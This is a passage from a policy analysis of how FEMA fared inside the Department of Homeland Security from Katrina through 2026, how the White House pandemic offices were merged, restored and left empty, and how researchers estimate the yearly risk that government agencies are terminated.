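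Some of that three-quarters of the money still helped prepare for hurricanes. A radio or a trained rescue team is useful after a terrorist attack or a hurricane, and GAO found that most of the capabilities the department wanted from first responders applied to both. Total grants had also grown enormously since 2001, so preparedness for natural disasters probably suffered less from lost money than from reduced attention from senior officials and fewer exercises that tested specific problems, such as evacuating people without cars.

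In July 2004, FEMA brought federal, state and local officials together in Louisiana for an exercise to plan for "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. The officials drafted plans for search and rescue, temporary shelter and medical care, but many were still unfinished when Katrina arrived 13 months later. A shortage of money had delayed some of the follow-up meetings.

FEMA was also short of staff. The Senate committee that investigated Katrina found that more than 15% of FEMA's jobs had been vacant for over a year before the storm. Michael Brown, who succeeded Allbaugh in 2003, complained that the department was taking part of FEMA's operating budget for its own shared costs.

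### Did absorption cause the failures in Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed and water covered about 80% of the city. Tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome stadium and the convention center, where FEMA was slow to deliver food, water and buses. Well over a thousand people died in the disaster.

Brown told Congress afterward that the department's focus on terrorism had weakened the country's ability to respond to natural disasters, according to Hogue and Bea. Chertoff answered that the department and FEMA still prepared for all hazards. Neither was neutral, since Brown had just lost his job and Chertoff was defending his department.

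The chain of command is the best evidence for Brown's position. The secretary now stood between FEMA and the president, and the response plan required the secretary to name a "principal federal official" for a major disaster. Chertoff named Brown only on August 30, the day after the storm hit. Brown disliked the arrangement and went directly to the White House. He later told senators that calling Chertoff would have wasted time. Brown deserves some of the blame, but such a dispute could hardly have happened when FEMA reported directly to the president.

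Chertoff's reorganization is weaker evidence, although critics often mention it. It did not begin until October 1, 2005, a month after Katrina, so it cannot explain what went wrong in August. FEMA had already lost its terrorism preparedness work and several grant programs by August, but those losses would mainly have affected how well states and cities prepared, and they don't directly explain why buses were late.

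A second explanation is FEMA's leadership. Brown had spent about a decade at an association for owners of Arabian horses before joining FEMA, and several other senior officials had come from political campaigns. David Lewis's *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) found that federal programs run by political appointees generally got lower management ratings than those run by career officials. Allbaugh brought Brown into FEMA in 2001, two years before the agency joined the department, so the move did not cause that appointment. But Brown had worked on many disasters by 2005 and was no longer a complete novice.

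State and local governments failed too, and the House committee that investigated the disaster found failures at every level of government. New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until the day before landfall, and it had no workable plan for the many residents without cars. Hundreds of school and city buses sat in the flood. Louisiana's emergency agency was small and soon overwhelmed. These local and state failures mattered because FEMA's job is to support and coordinate, and it has few rescuers of its own. It depended on local officials to say what they needed, and many of them had lost their phones, vehicles and offices.

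Witt's FEMA had also never faced a disaster quite like Katrina. The storm damaged an area about as large as Great Britain, and defects in levees that the Army Corps of Engineers had designed let it flood a major city. Better leadership might have brought buses and water a day or two sooner, but it would not have prevented the flood.

Three comparisons help to separate these explanations. In 1992 FEMA was independent and still responded badly to Hurricane Andrew, so it could perform poorly without being part of a department. In 2004 Brown's FEMA, already inside the department, handled four hurricanes in Florida within about six weeks. It wasted some money but got help to people reasonably quickly. But Florida had a much stronger state emergency agency than Louisiana, and none of the four storms flooded a large city. The Coast Guard joined the department on the same day as FEMA and still rescued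 more than 30,000 people after Katrina, which is hard to explain if absorption alone weakened agencies. However, the 2002 act had protected the Coast Guard's existing missions from the secretary, and FEMA had no such protection.

On balance, joining Homeland Security seems to have made a bad response in New Orleans worse by confusing the chain of command and taking staff and money from FEMA, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the disaster. The evidence that the move changed preparedness is much stronger, because the grants, functions and planning scenarios shifted on dates that are easy to check.

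### The case for staying in the department

By the end of May 2006, members of Congress had introduced 11 bills to reorganize the government's emergency management, eight of which would have made FEMA independent again, according to Hogue and Bea. Congress chose to keep FEMA in Homeland Security.

The Senate committee that investigated Katrina supported that choice. It wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency that stayed inside the department, where the new agency could work with the Coast Guard and with officials responsible for protecting power stations and ports. The same firefighters and hospitals respond to bombings and floods, so if FEMA had been separate, two federal agencies might have given them competing instructions. Another reorganization would also have taken time and money just as FEMA was trying to recover from Katrina.

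Later events give this argument some support. FEMA was still in the department in 2012, when its response to Hurricane Sandy earned far more praise than its response to Katrina had. After Sandy, and again in 2017 and 2024, FEMA drew on volunteers from the rest of the department and other federal agencies through the Surge Capacity Force. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Barack Obama, told the Senate in 2009 that the agency should stay in the department. A capable administrator with a secretary who left the agency alone could evidently run it well there, though Congress could not count on always having both.

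### What Congress wrote into law in 2006

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in October 2006. It returned most of the preparedness work and grants to FEMA, including the terrorism grants that Congress had denied it in 2002. The act also limited what future secretaries could do:

- FEMA must remain a "distinct entity within the Department".
- The secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to carry them out.
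- The secretary may not divert any asset, function or mission of FEMA to the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department. Temporary assignments are allowed if they do not reduce FEMA's capability.
- The administrator needs the Senate's approval, demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security, and at least five years of executive leadership and management experience.

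The act also made the administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management and allowed the president to bring that person into the cabinet during a disaster.

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. It is easy to check whether FEMA still exists as a separate organization, but whether the secretary has "substantially" reduced its capability is a matter of judgment, and the act set no specific penalty for doing so. Most of the limits also apply to the secretary, so they offer little protection against a president who wants to shrink the agency. Bush objected even to the experience requirement. In his signing statement, he wrote that it ruled out many of the people best qualified for the job and that he would interpret it in line with the president's constitutional appointment power.

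The 2006 act's limits on moving money had gaps from the start, because annual spending laws let the department transfer limited sums between its agencies. Despite the act, the department told Congress in 2019 that it would move $271 million to immigration enforcement, including $155 million from FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. The fund still had billions, so the transfer probably did little immediate damage, but it happened at the start of the peak hurricane season.

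### The threat of abolition

The 2006 protections faced a much harder test in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and within days suggested "getting rid of" FEMA. He set up a FEMA Review Council, chaired by the secretaries of homeland security and defense, to review the whole agency. At about the same time, he dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had created in the 2006 act to advise FEMA's administrator. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) describes how Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, repeated the president's call to eliminate FEMA in its existing form, while other members of the review council wanted narrower changes.

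The government put Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL, temporarily in charge of FEMA. On May 7, 2025, he told a House subcommittee that he did not think eliminating the agency was in the best interest of the American people. The department removed him the next day, as Roll Call's *Republican senators question Trump's plans to change FEMA* (2025) reports. The 2006 act did not protect officials who gave Congress unwelcome opinions. Hamilton's replacement, David Richardson, came from the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

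Abolishing FEMA had little support in Congress. At a House hearing in July 2025, Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, said that 434 of the 435 House members appeared to agree that FEMA should be kept. His count was rhetorical, since most members had never voted on the question, but Republicans from states that often need disaster aid had reason to keep the agency. The public seemed to agree. The review council received more than 11,700 comments, and according to one outside group's analysis, most of them strongly supported maintaining FEMA's capacity.

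The council was due to report in late 2025 but did not finish until May 7, 2026, partly because its members disagreed over a draft proposal to cut FEMA's staff by half. In the final report, the council dropped that figure but still favored a smaller workforce. It recommended raising the amount of damage a state must suffer before it qualifies for some kinds of aid. It also proposed paying states a lump sum soon after a disaster, based on the hazard and the number of people affected, instead of reimbursing them project by project. The president could make the first change alone, but Congress would probably have to approve the second. The council did not discuss the future of grants for reducing damage before disasters in the report.

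By June 2026 the administration was increasingly signaling that it would not dismantle FEMA, according to the Associated Press article *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026). FEMA was well protected from abolition because Congress had established it by law and few members wanted to repeal that law. Its preparedness work has fewer defenders because voters tend to reward politicians more for disaster relief than for prevention.

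### Staff, money and control since 2025

FEMA had no confirmed administrator from January 2025 until August 2026, the longest such gap in at least 15 years, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). Four people ran it in turn as "senior official performing the duties" of administrator. Hamilton and Richardson served first, followed by Karen Evans, who held the post in April 2026 when Stanton (2026) wrote to FEMA to open an investigation, and then Bob Fenton, a respected longtime FEMA official. Fugate said in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) that an acting head is in no position to start new programs. In effect, a president could avoid the experience requirement for a year and a half by leaving the job unfilled.

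Meanwhile, more than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal 2025, 55% more than the year before. By June 2026 it had 20,300 employees, down 22% since January 2025 but still about three times as many as in 2002, counting its reserves. GAO found that FEMA's leaders had made the cuts without working out how many people they needed. FEMA also rescinded its strategic plan in 2025 and had not replaced it by August 2026.

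Some of these problems are older than the second Trump administration. GAO estimated that FEMA was about 35% short of the staff it needed at the start of fiscal 2022. In November 2024, after two large hurricanes, only 4% of its main disaster workforce was available to deploy to another disaster. In July 2025, when floods killed more than 130 people in Texas, 15% was available. It is therefore hard to tell how much the cuts worsened the response to those floods, though GAO found that fewer call center staff made it harder for FEMA to help survivors.

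Most of the departures followed the president's government-wide firings, buyouts and hiring freeze. The 2006 act's limits on the secretary did little to prevent these departures. The act's ban on reducing FEMA's capability applies more directly to two decisions made inside the department.

Noem required her personal approval for every FEMA contract and grant above $100,000. Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, told the House hearing in July 2025 that this rule had delayed search and rescue teams in Texas by more than 72 hours and allowed a call center contract to lapse the day after the flood. *FEMA Employees* (2025), a declaration that staff members sent to Congress that August, also blamed the rule for delays of up to 72 hours and quoted the 2006 act against it. Noem and Trump called the response the best in FEMA's history. The accounts of delay come from opponents of the policy, but requiring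 her approval above $100,000 very likely slowed an agency that spends billions of dollars a year.

The other decision was to send FEMA staff to help with immigration enforcement from August 2025. *Stretched Thin* (2026), a report by Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, alleges that this broke the ban on diverting FEMA's assets. Much of the report relies on anonymous witnesses, but its central fact comes from FEMA, which told GAO in writing that its volunteers had provided "operational planning support for executing arrests, raids, and patrols". It is less clear whether this was illegal, because the act allows temporary assignments that leave FEMA's capability intact.

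Earlier administrations had also lent FEMA staff to the border, usually to help house and process migrants. FEMA's specialist disaster teams spent 502 deployment days on work outside the main disaster relief law between 2014 and 2021, and the agency warned at the time that this was reducing its readiness. The Democratic report recommends adding enforceable penalties to the 2006 act, which implies that the current ban is weak.

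In April 2025, FEMA also announced it was ending Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, its largest grant program for reducing damage before disasters. Twenty states sued, and in December a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful. The states stood to lose specific sums of money, which gave them a clear reason to sue and was much easier to argue in court than a decline in FEMA's "capability".

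### Hamilton's return

In May 2026 Trump nominated Hamilton, whom the administration had fired a year earlier, to be FEMA's permanent administrator. Hamilton had never led a state or local emergency agency. In *Senate Committee Considers Cameron Hamilton Appointment to FEMA Administrator*, written for a housing advocacy group, Patton (2026) doubted that Hamilton met the legal requirement for emergency management experience.

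The Senate homeland security committee approved Hamilton's nomination in July over Democratic opposition (Frank, 2026, *FEMA nominee wins committee approval over Democratic opposition*). The full Senate confirmed Hamilton on August 7, largely along party lines, in a single vote that also covered 73 other nominees. The experience requirement gave opponents an argument, but in practice it works only if the Senate is willing to reject a nominee.

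Hamilton's confirmation still had advantages for FEMA. Associations of state and local officials welcomed it because the agency could finally make long-term decisions. The department had also told GAO that a new strategic plan would have to wait for a confirmed administrator. On November 19, Hamilton told a House panel that FEMA needed immediate and lasting reform but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

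### The bill to make FEMA independent

The most serious attempt to undo the 2003 transfer is a bill by Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and Larsen, its senior Democrat. The committee approved it 57 to 3 in September 2025. The bill had 87 cosponsors from both parties by the end of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). The main associations of emergency managers, cities and counties also support it.

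The bill would take FEMA out of the department and have the administrator report to the president. It would remove "acts of terrorism" from the agency's stated mission, give it its own inspector general and restore the advisory council that Trump dismissed. It would also call FEMA a "cabinet-level" agency, although presidents decide who sits in the cabinet.

In *Written Testimony of Craig Fugate*, Fugate (2026) told the committee in July that the case for making FEMA independent was stronger than when he had argued for keeping it in the department. He also warned that direct access to the president would mean little if White House offices could rewrite the administrator's advice first. If FEMA stays in the department, he wants Congress to limit the secretary's power over its daily operations.

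Independence would fix some of the problems of the past two years. No secretary could hold up FEMA's contracts, and it would be harder to send its staff to work on immigration. But Trump could still have frozen hiring, left the top job unfilled and dismissed Hamilton. The president also decides which disasters qualify for federal aid. Frank reports that in July 2026 Trump denied aid to four Democratic-led states that had met the federal requirements. The bill would make the president explain such decisions in detail, but the president would still make them.

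The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*), and no senator had introduced a companion bill. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

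## How White House pandemic offices were merged, restored and left empty

The White House's pandemic offices were always tiny compared with FEMA. The largest had about 20 people and no laboratories, medicines or trucks of its own. Its job was to get much bigger agencies to work together.

### Why a small office matters

No single US agency is in charge of responding to a pandemic. When bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024, the Department of Agriculture was responsible for the cows, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for infected farm workers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the safety of milk. Another part of the health department managed the vaccine stockpile. An outbreak abroad also involves diplomats, aid workers and sometimes soldiers.

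These agencies need information from one another, and they sometimes want different things. For example, health officials want farmers to report sick cows quickly, but a farmer may hesitate if reporting costs money. The White House's pandemic office helped set up a program that compensated dairy farmers and tested milk for new outbreaks. Goodman reported in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* (CNN, early 2025) that the office also held regular calls between the agencies, daily at first, so that they all had the same facts.

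An agency in one department cannot give orders to an agency in another. "Somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge," a former official said in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (July 2026).

The government learned this during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. In May 2014 the White House asked the health department to coordinate the American response, with the US Agency for International Development (USAID) running operations and the CDC leading on medical questions. The epidemic kept growing, and several Americans caught the disease. In October President Barack Obama appointed an Ebola coordinator, who eventually led the agencies from the White House, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group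 KFF.

### A post that presidents kept abolishing

In 2016 the Obama administration created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that advises the president on security. The council's staff work in small teams called directorates, which presidents and their national security advisers can create, merge or close without asking Congress.

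Earlier presidents had already created and abolished similar posts. Kenneth Bernard held one under Bill Clinton in 1998. George W. Bush abolished it in 2001 and brought it back a year later, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. Obama abolished it again, then created the new directorate in his second term. Bernard's history appears in *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020), a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Presidents of both parties did this, so a change of president seems to have mattered more than the new president's party.

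Beth Cameron, a civil servant, was the first head of Obama's directorate. Her team watched for outbreaks that might spread, such as a deadly flu in China and yellow fever in Angola, and helped other countries improve their laboratories and disease reporting. The team reported to a senior response coordinator and to the president's national security and homeland security advisers.

The directorate survived the change of president in January 2017. Cameron stayed until March, and Donald Trump then appointed Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who had run a respected malaria program under Bush and Obama.

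John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began shrinking the council's staff. Ziemer left on May 8, the day Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, and Bolton did not replace him. Two members of Ziemer's team joined a unit for weapons of mass destruction, and another official's job moved to a unit for international organizations, according to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald carried. An unnamed administration official told the Post, "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains."

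### Closed or merged?

Few people outside Washington noticed the change until COVID-19 arrived. On March 13, 2020, Cameron published *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020) in the Washington Post. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate for a year, replied three days later in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020).

Despite their conflicting headlines, Cameron and Morrison both accepted that the separate directorate ended in 2018 and that experts on biological threats stayed at the White House. Cameron acknowledged that Bolton may have wanted only a smaller, simpler staff, but she thought the change might also have been a deliberate downgrade.

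Cameron considered the office closed because there was no longer a team that worked only on disease and whose head could warn the president's top advisers directly. Morrison was referring to the office's work. He explained that the White House had combined three directorates, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, into one for "counterproliferation and biodefense". Its staff drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an executive order on modernizing flu vaccines. Morrison thought the merger had, if anything, made the team stronger, because experts in related subjects could work together.

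The merger ended the directorate as a separate organization and absorbed it into a larger body, as happened to the National Biological Service. Cameron was right that the organization had ended, and Morrison was largely right that its function continued.

Morrison's account is weakest on Ebola. He wrote that his staff had coordinated the American response to the epidemic in Congo from 2018 to 2020. KFF found that nobody at the NSC had the job of leading that response, and that the departments and agencies did most of the coordination. Morrison's staff may well have arranged meetings and passed on information, but this is less than his article implies. The head of the merged directorate also had to deal with nuclear and chemical weapons, which in most weeks probably seemed more urgent than a disease that had not yet appeared.

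### What COVID-19 can and cannot settle

Cameron conceded that it was "impossible to assess the full impact" of the 2018 decision, but in the same paragraph she said it had clearly contributed to a sluggish response to COVID-19.

Some evidence from before the pandemic supports her. From January to August 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an imaginary flu that killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described how underprepared and uncoordinated the government would be, according to a summary by KFF Health News. In November 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended restoring the senior NSC post.

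But the exercises took place after the merger, so they can't show that coordination was better before it. Luciana Borio, a member of Ziemer's team, gave a talk about pandemic flu the day before his departure became public. She asked, "Are we ready to respond?" and answered, "I fear the answer is no," so the country was evidently not ready even while it still had the directorate.

Other failures in early 2020 included the faulty test kits the CDC sent out and the president's repeated playing down of the virus. A senior official working only on pandemics might have noticed the testing failure sooner and pressed the FDA to let more laboratories use their own tests, but could not have made the president take the advice. The White House did have a written plan, a pandemic "playbook" inherited from the Obama administration. According to Just Security, an NSC official described it in March 2020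 as out of date and superseded by newer plans.

A Democratic congressman asked Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, whether dismantling the office had been a mistake. Fauci didn't call it one. "I would say we worked very well with that office," he answered. "It would be nice if the office was still there." The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. The merger probably slowed the government somewhat in January and February 2020, but nobody can say by how much. The testing failures and the president's own decisions very likely mattered more.

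### The office that Congress created

Joe Biden restored the directorate by executive order as soon as he took office in 2021, according to TIME, and Cameron returned to rebuild it. A later president could still close it as easily as Bolton had.

In December 2022 Congress therefore passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a second body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, inside the Executive Office of the President. Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, had written the act with Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force major general. It focused on threats at home, while the NSC directorate remained in place and focused on threats abroad.

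The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* gives the office's director a long list of duties. The director must:

- advise the president on all matters of pandemic policy, as the principal adviser;
- give departments strategic direction and help to settle which of them is responsible for what;
- oversee the coordination of federal work on vaccines, drugs and tests, from research to purchase;
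- lead a regular working group that includes the health, homeland security and defense departments;
- see that agencies act on the lessons of past outbreaks and exercises, as far as feasible;
- publish an outlook on coming threats, and report to two committees of Congress every two years.

Congress gave the office no budget for these duties. Other agencies lent it staff and kept paying their salaries. The office cost about $2 million in 2024. Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million to enlarge it in 2025, but Congress never set the money aside. Friedrichs estimated that doing everything in the law would cost about $6.8 million a year.

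Sources disagree about how many people worked there. NOTUS gives a peak of 15 in 2024, and Goodman gives about 20. Nikki Romanik, the deputy director, wrote in Think Global Health that there were more than 20. TIME counted 18 in January 2025, including 14 career staff. Some sources may have left out people on loan or counted on a different date. TIME's figure is probably the most reliable because it refers to a particular week.

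### How the office emptied

Trump told TIME in April 2024 that he would probably disband the office, which he called a "way of giving out pork". He argued that the country had learned a lot from COVID-19 and that "we can mobilize". The complaint about cost is weak, since $2 million is trivial for the federal government. It is more reasonable to doubt whether the government needs a standing office if agencies can react quickly without one.

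Trump could not abolish the office alone, but he could leave it unstaffed. It emptied mainly because people left and his administration did not replace them. Friedrichs and Romanik were political appointees, who normally leave when the presidency changes hands. Several of the career staff were on loan and returned to their agencies. NOTUS reported in September 2025 that the administration had fired most of the office's employees, but the largest drop in staff, from 18 to six, came as Biden left office.

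| Date | Pandemic office | NSC directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2025 | 18 people, more than half about to leave | Separate team for global threats |
| After the inauguration | Six people | Gerald Parker, with a small team from the previous administration |
| End of June 2025 | Nobody | Parker, with few staff |
| End of July 2025 | Nobody | No leader and one part-time employee |
| July 2026 | Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department | Rachel Idowu, director for bioresponse |

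Parker, a veterinarian and former commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, almost certainly never led the pandemic office, despite many reports that he did during these months. CBS News identified him as its head in February 2025, other outlets repeated this, and NOTUS was still describing him that way in July 2026.

The best evidence on whether Parker led the pandemic office is STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, a July 2025 report by Katherine Eban, much of which hogvet51 quotes in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. Officials told Eban that the White House had never formally appointed Parker to the office and had never corrected the earlier stories that said he led it. He instead led the NSC's biosecurity directorate, and took on some of the pandemic office's work as it shrank. Romanik, who knew the office from the inside,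 gives the same account, and Goodman had already reported Parker's NSC title. The reports that he led the office don't quote an announcement, because the White House did not make one.

Parker spent months trying to hire people for the directorate, but the White House blocked him. He resigned in July 2025, after about six months. After that, neither White House body had a leader.

### "Together handling" the work

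The White House denied that it had lost its expertise. In July 2025 it told STAT that responsibility for biosecurity and pandemics had moved to the Homeland Security Council, which shares its staff with the NSC. A year later a spokesperson told NOTUS that those two councils and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions", in partnership with the agencies.

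There are good reasons to run this work from the NSC. Raj Panjabi, who led the directorate under Biden, told Goodman that the council has a strong policymaking process and its staff can use a separate computer system that is sometimes necessary. A president is also entitled to prefer one group of advisers to another.

But these councils consist of senior officials who meet to make decisions, and someone has to do the work between meetings. In its 2025 explanation, the White House said which council was responsible but not who was doing the work. At the time, the biosecurity directorate had one part-time employee. Morrison had a much better case in 2020 because he could point to a staff and the documents they had written.

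### What was left undone

Former officials told NOTUS that several tasks had been left unfinished or neglected. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for "gain-of-function" research, which can make a germ more dangerous, and set deadlines of up to 180 days. The rules were still unfinished in July 2026. One former official blamed constant turnover among the White House staff who handled the subject. But Trump had assigned the job to the White House science office, so the empty pandemic office was at most part of the problem.

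Friedrichs's staff had also written a Playbook for Biological Incident Response, which set out how agencies should work together in an outbreak. Friedrichs took a copy to an exercise for Trump's incoming cabinet the week before the inauguration. The playbook went to the NSC when the office emptied, and former officials did not know whether anyone was following it.

The regular calls about bird flu were still weekly when Biden left office, but fell to about two a month by early 2025. The law also required the office to report to Congress every two years, starting by the end of June 2024. The next report would be due around June 2026, when the office had no staff to write it.

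Most of this testimony comes from people who worked in or alongside the office, many of them anonymous, and they have reason to think their work mattered. KFF's comparison of three Ebola epidemics depends less on their opinions and is more favorable to the administration.

Laboratories confirmed a new Ebola outbreak in Congo on May 15, 2026, and the State Department announced $23 million in aid four days later. The CDC opened its emergency operations center within two days, compared with 110 days in 2014 and about ten months in the epidemic that began in 2018. The pandemic office was empty during this response, which gives some support to Trump's claim that the government can mobilize.

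Agencies with money and staff can start quickly on their own. Coordination probably matters more as an outbreak grows and more departments join the response. KFF warned that a lack of coordination could hurt the American response over time. By July 25, the third-largest Ebola outbreak on record had reached about 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that the administration was considering an Ebola coordinator, the solution Obama improvised in 2014.

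### One person in the office, then perhaps none

At the start of July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of the pandemic office. Brenner, a doctor, worked on the federal COVID-19 response under Trump and Biden. She had been senior counselor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., since April. She is publicly skeptical of COVID-19 vaccines and wrote in a memo that there was no evidence they benefited children, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post*.

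Two former health officials nevertheless told NOTUS that Brenner and Idowu were experienced and well placed to improve the government's response, but they worried more that there were too few staff. Another former official told it that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". SEJ's count of two employees in 2026 probably includes Idowu, who works for the NSC, which would leave Brenner as the office's only employee.

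On November 30 Kennedy announced that Brenner would become acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* had listed her as director of the pandemic office as recently as November 10. In early December it was unclear who, if anyone, would replace her there. She can hardly run the office properly while leading a large regulator, and she may be at the FDA for some time. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts now expect the FDA to go without a permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

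### Why nobody could make the president fill it

Murray said in 2025 that Trump "cannot legally disband" the office, and Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, agreed that a president can't dismantle an agency Congress set up. They were right, but the law did very little to ensure that anyone worked in the office.

Under the act, a director "appointed by the President" heads the office, but the act sets no deadline for the appointment and does not name anyone to take over if the post is vacant. The director "may" hire up to 25 people but doesn't have to hire any. Because the director holds this power, a vacancy at the top also makes it hard to fill the jobs below. The director also has the duty to report to Congress, so while the post was empty, a committee had no official to blame for a missing report. Other agencies are "authorized" to give the director information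 but not required to. The act contains no penalty for failing to follow these provisions.

The office was more vulnerable because Congress had not set aside money for it. Its defenders could therefore make little use of the general rules against withholding approved funds. With its own budget, the office could also have hired permanent employees, who would have had no home agency to return to in January 2025. The administration could still have dismissed them, but it would have had to do so openly.

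A lawsuit over the pandemic office would have been difficult. Twenty states could sue over FEMA's canceled grants because each stood to lose money. But that office gave advice and arranged meetings, and it is hard to prove a specific loss from a meeting that did not happen. Courts are also very reluctant to give orders directly to a president.

Members of Congress had other ways to apply pressure, such as hearings, conditions on spending and delays to the president's nominees. But Trump's party controlled both houses in 2025 and 2026. Burr, the act's Republican author, had left the Senate, and Murray could complain but was in the minority.

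The act did have some practical value. Goodman explains that the public can request the office's records, whereas a different law shields the NSC's. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) used this right to request the office's pandemic plans and records of Brenner's appointment. The act also let Trump refill the office without asking Congress, though he could have done the same with an NSC directorate.

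The act did not stop the office from losing all its staff in 2025. The directorate had no such legal protection when it was merged in 2018, yet at least some of its experts kept working on disease at the White House. These episodes suggest that legal protection matters less for an advisory office than whether the president wants its advice, though two cases under the same president can't show that such protection is useless.

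Congress could pass a stricter law that sets a deadline for appointing a director, gives the office a separate budget and requires the Senate to confirm the nominee. Senate confirmation might achieve little. The health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response already needs it, and in November 2026 KFF's list of officials showed only a deputy for that post. A deadline and a budget would probably do more, because Congress can easily see a missed date or unspent money. But the office also needs the president's backing to settle disputes between departments, and Congress cannot supply that by law.

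## How often agencies are terminated and how much a change of party adds

OTA, FEMA and the pandemic offices are well known partly because politicians attacked them, so we cannot judge from them how likely an ordinary agency is to be terminated, or whether a new party in power usually makes much difference. To find out, researchers have listed the agencies a government created over several decades and recorded which ones ended and when.

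### Turning deaths into a yearly risk

Researchers can estimate the average hazard rate for a group of agencies by dividing the number that ended by the total years the agencies existed. Suppose a government creates three agencies. One closes after two years, another after five, and the third is still open after 13. Two-thirds of the agencies have closed, but the three existed for a combined 20 years, so the average hazard rate was 10% a year.

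Small differences in the annual risk of termination matter over time. If the risk is 4% a year, about 66 of every 100 agencies will still exist after ten years, compared with about 43 if it is 8%.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15% of the organizations that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, or about 0.3% a year. Herbert Kaufman's lower figure of 6%, or 27 deaths among 421 organizations, understates the risk. Most of the 421 were founded after 1923 and were included only because they still existed in 1973, so all 27 deaths came from the older group.

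Even this figure is probably too low for a typical agency. Kaufman's study started with organizations that existed in 1923, so it left out those that had already closed. It also covered only the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Kaufman admitted that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

### What Lewis counted

Lewis started with the United States Government Manual, an official handbook whose appendix lists agencies that have ended since 1933. He excluded agencies that had only been renamed or transferred whole, and added those that were still open. This gave him 426 agencies created from 1946 to 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives the share as 62%, but 251 is 59% of 426. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure in its summary of the study.

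Lewis's main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, so agencies were terminated at an average rate of about 3.9% a year. Kuipers and colleagues gave a rate of only 1.2% for the same study, apparently because they spread the terminations over all 52 years, including years before many of the agencies existed.

The same calculation is possible for two other groups. Boin and colleagues followed the organizations that Franklin Roosevelt's government created in his first term, and Greasley and Hanretty followed British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

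| Agencies | Share that ended | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| US organizations that existed in 1923 | 15% by 1973 | About 0.3% a year |
| 63 US organizations created 1933–1936 | 75% by 2007 | 2.5% a year |
| 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% by 1997 | 3.9% a year |
| 723 British public bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% by 2008 | 7.4% a year |

The British rate is high partly because Greasley and Hanretty included advisory bodies and counted mergers and name changes as terminations. Most of the American agencies in the table lasted long enough to do useful work, but most agencies are not permanent.

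### How much a hostile president adds

Lewis expected politicians to close agencies that the other party had created. To test this he used a Cox proportional hazards model, which assumes that all agencies of the same age share a baseline hazard, and that each agency's circumstances multiply it:

hazard at age t = baseline at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x describes a circumstance, and its b measures how much that circumstance raises or lowers the hazard. For example, one x is 1 if the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency began, and 0 otherwise. Its b is 0.52, and exp(0.52) is about 1.7, so the hazard is roughly 67% higher under a president of the other party.

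| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the hazard |
|---|---|
| President of the other party | 67% higher |
| Different House majority | 30% higher, but uncertain |
| Unified government | About twice as high |
| War | About two and a half times as high |
| Republican president, whoever created the agency | 46% higher |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 3.7 times as high |
| Agency created by statute | About half as high |

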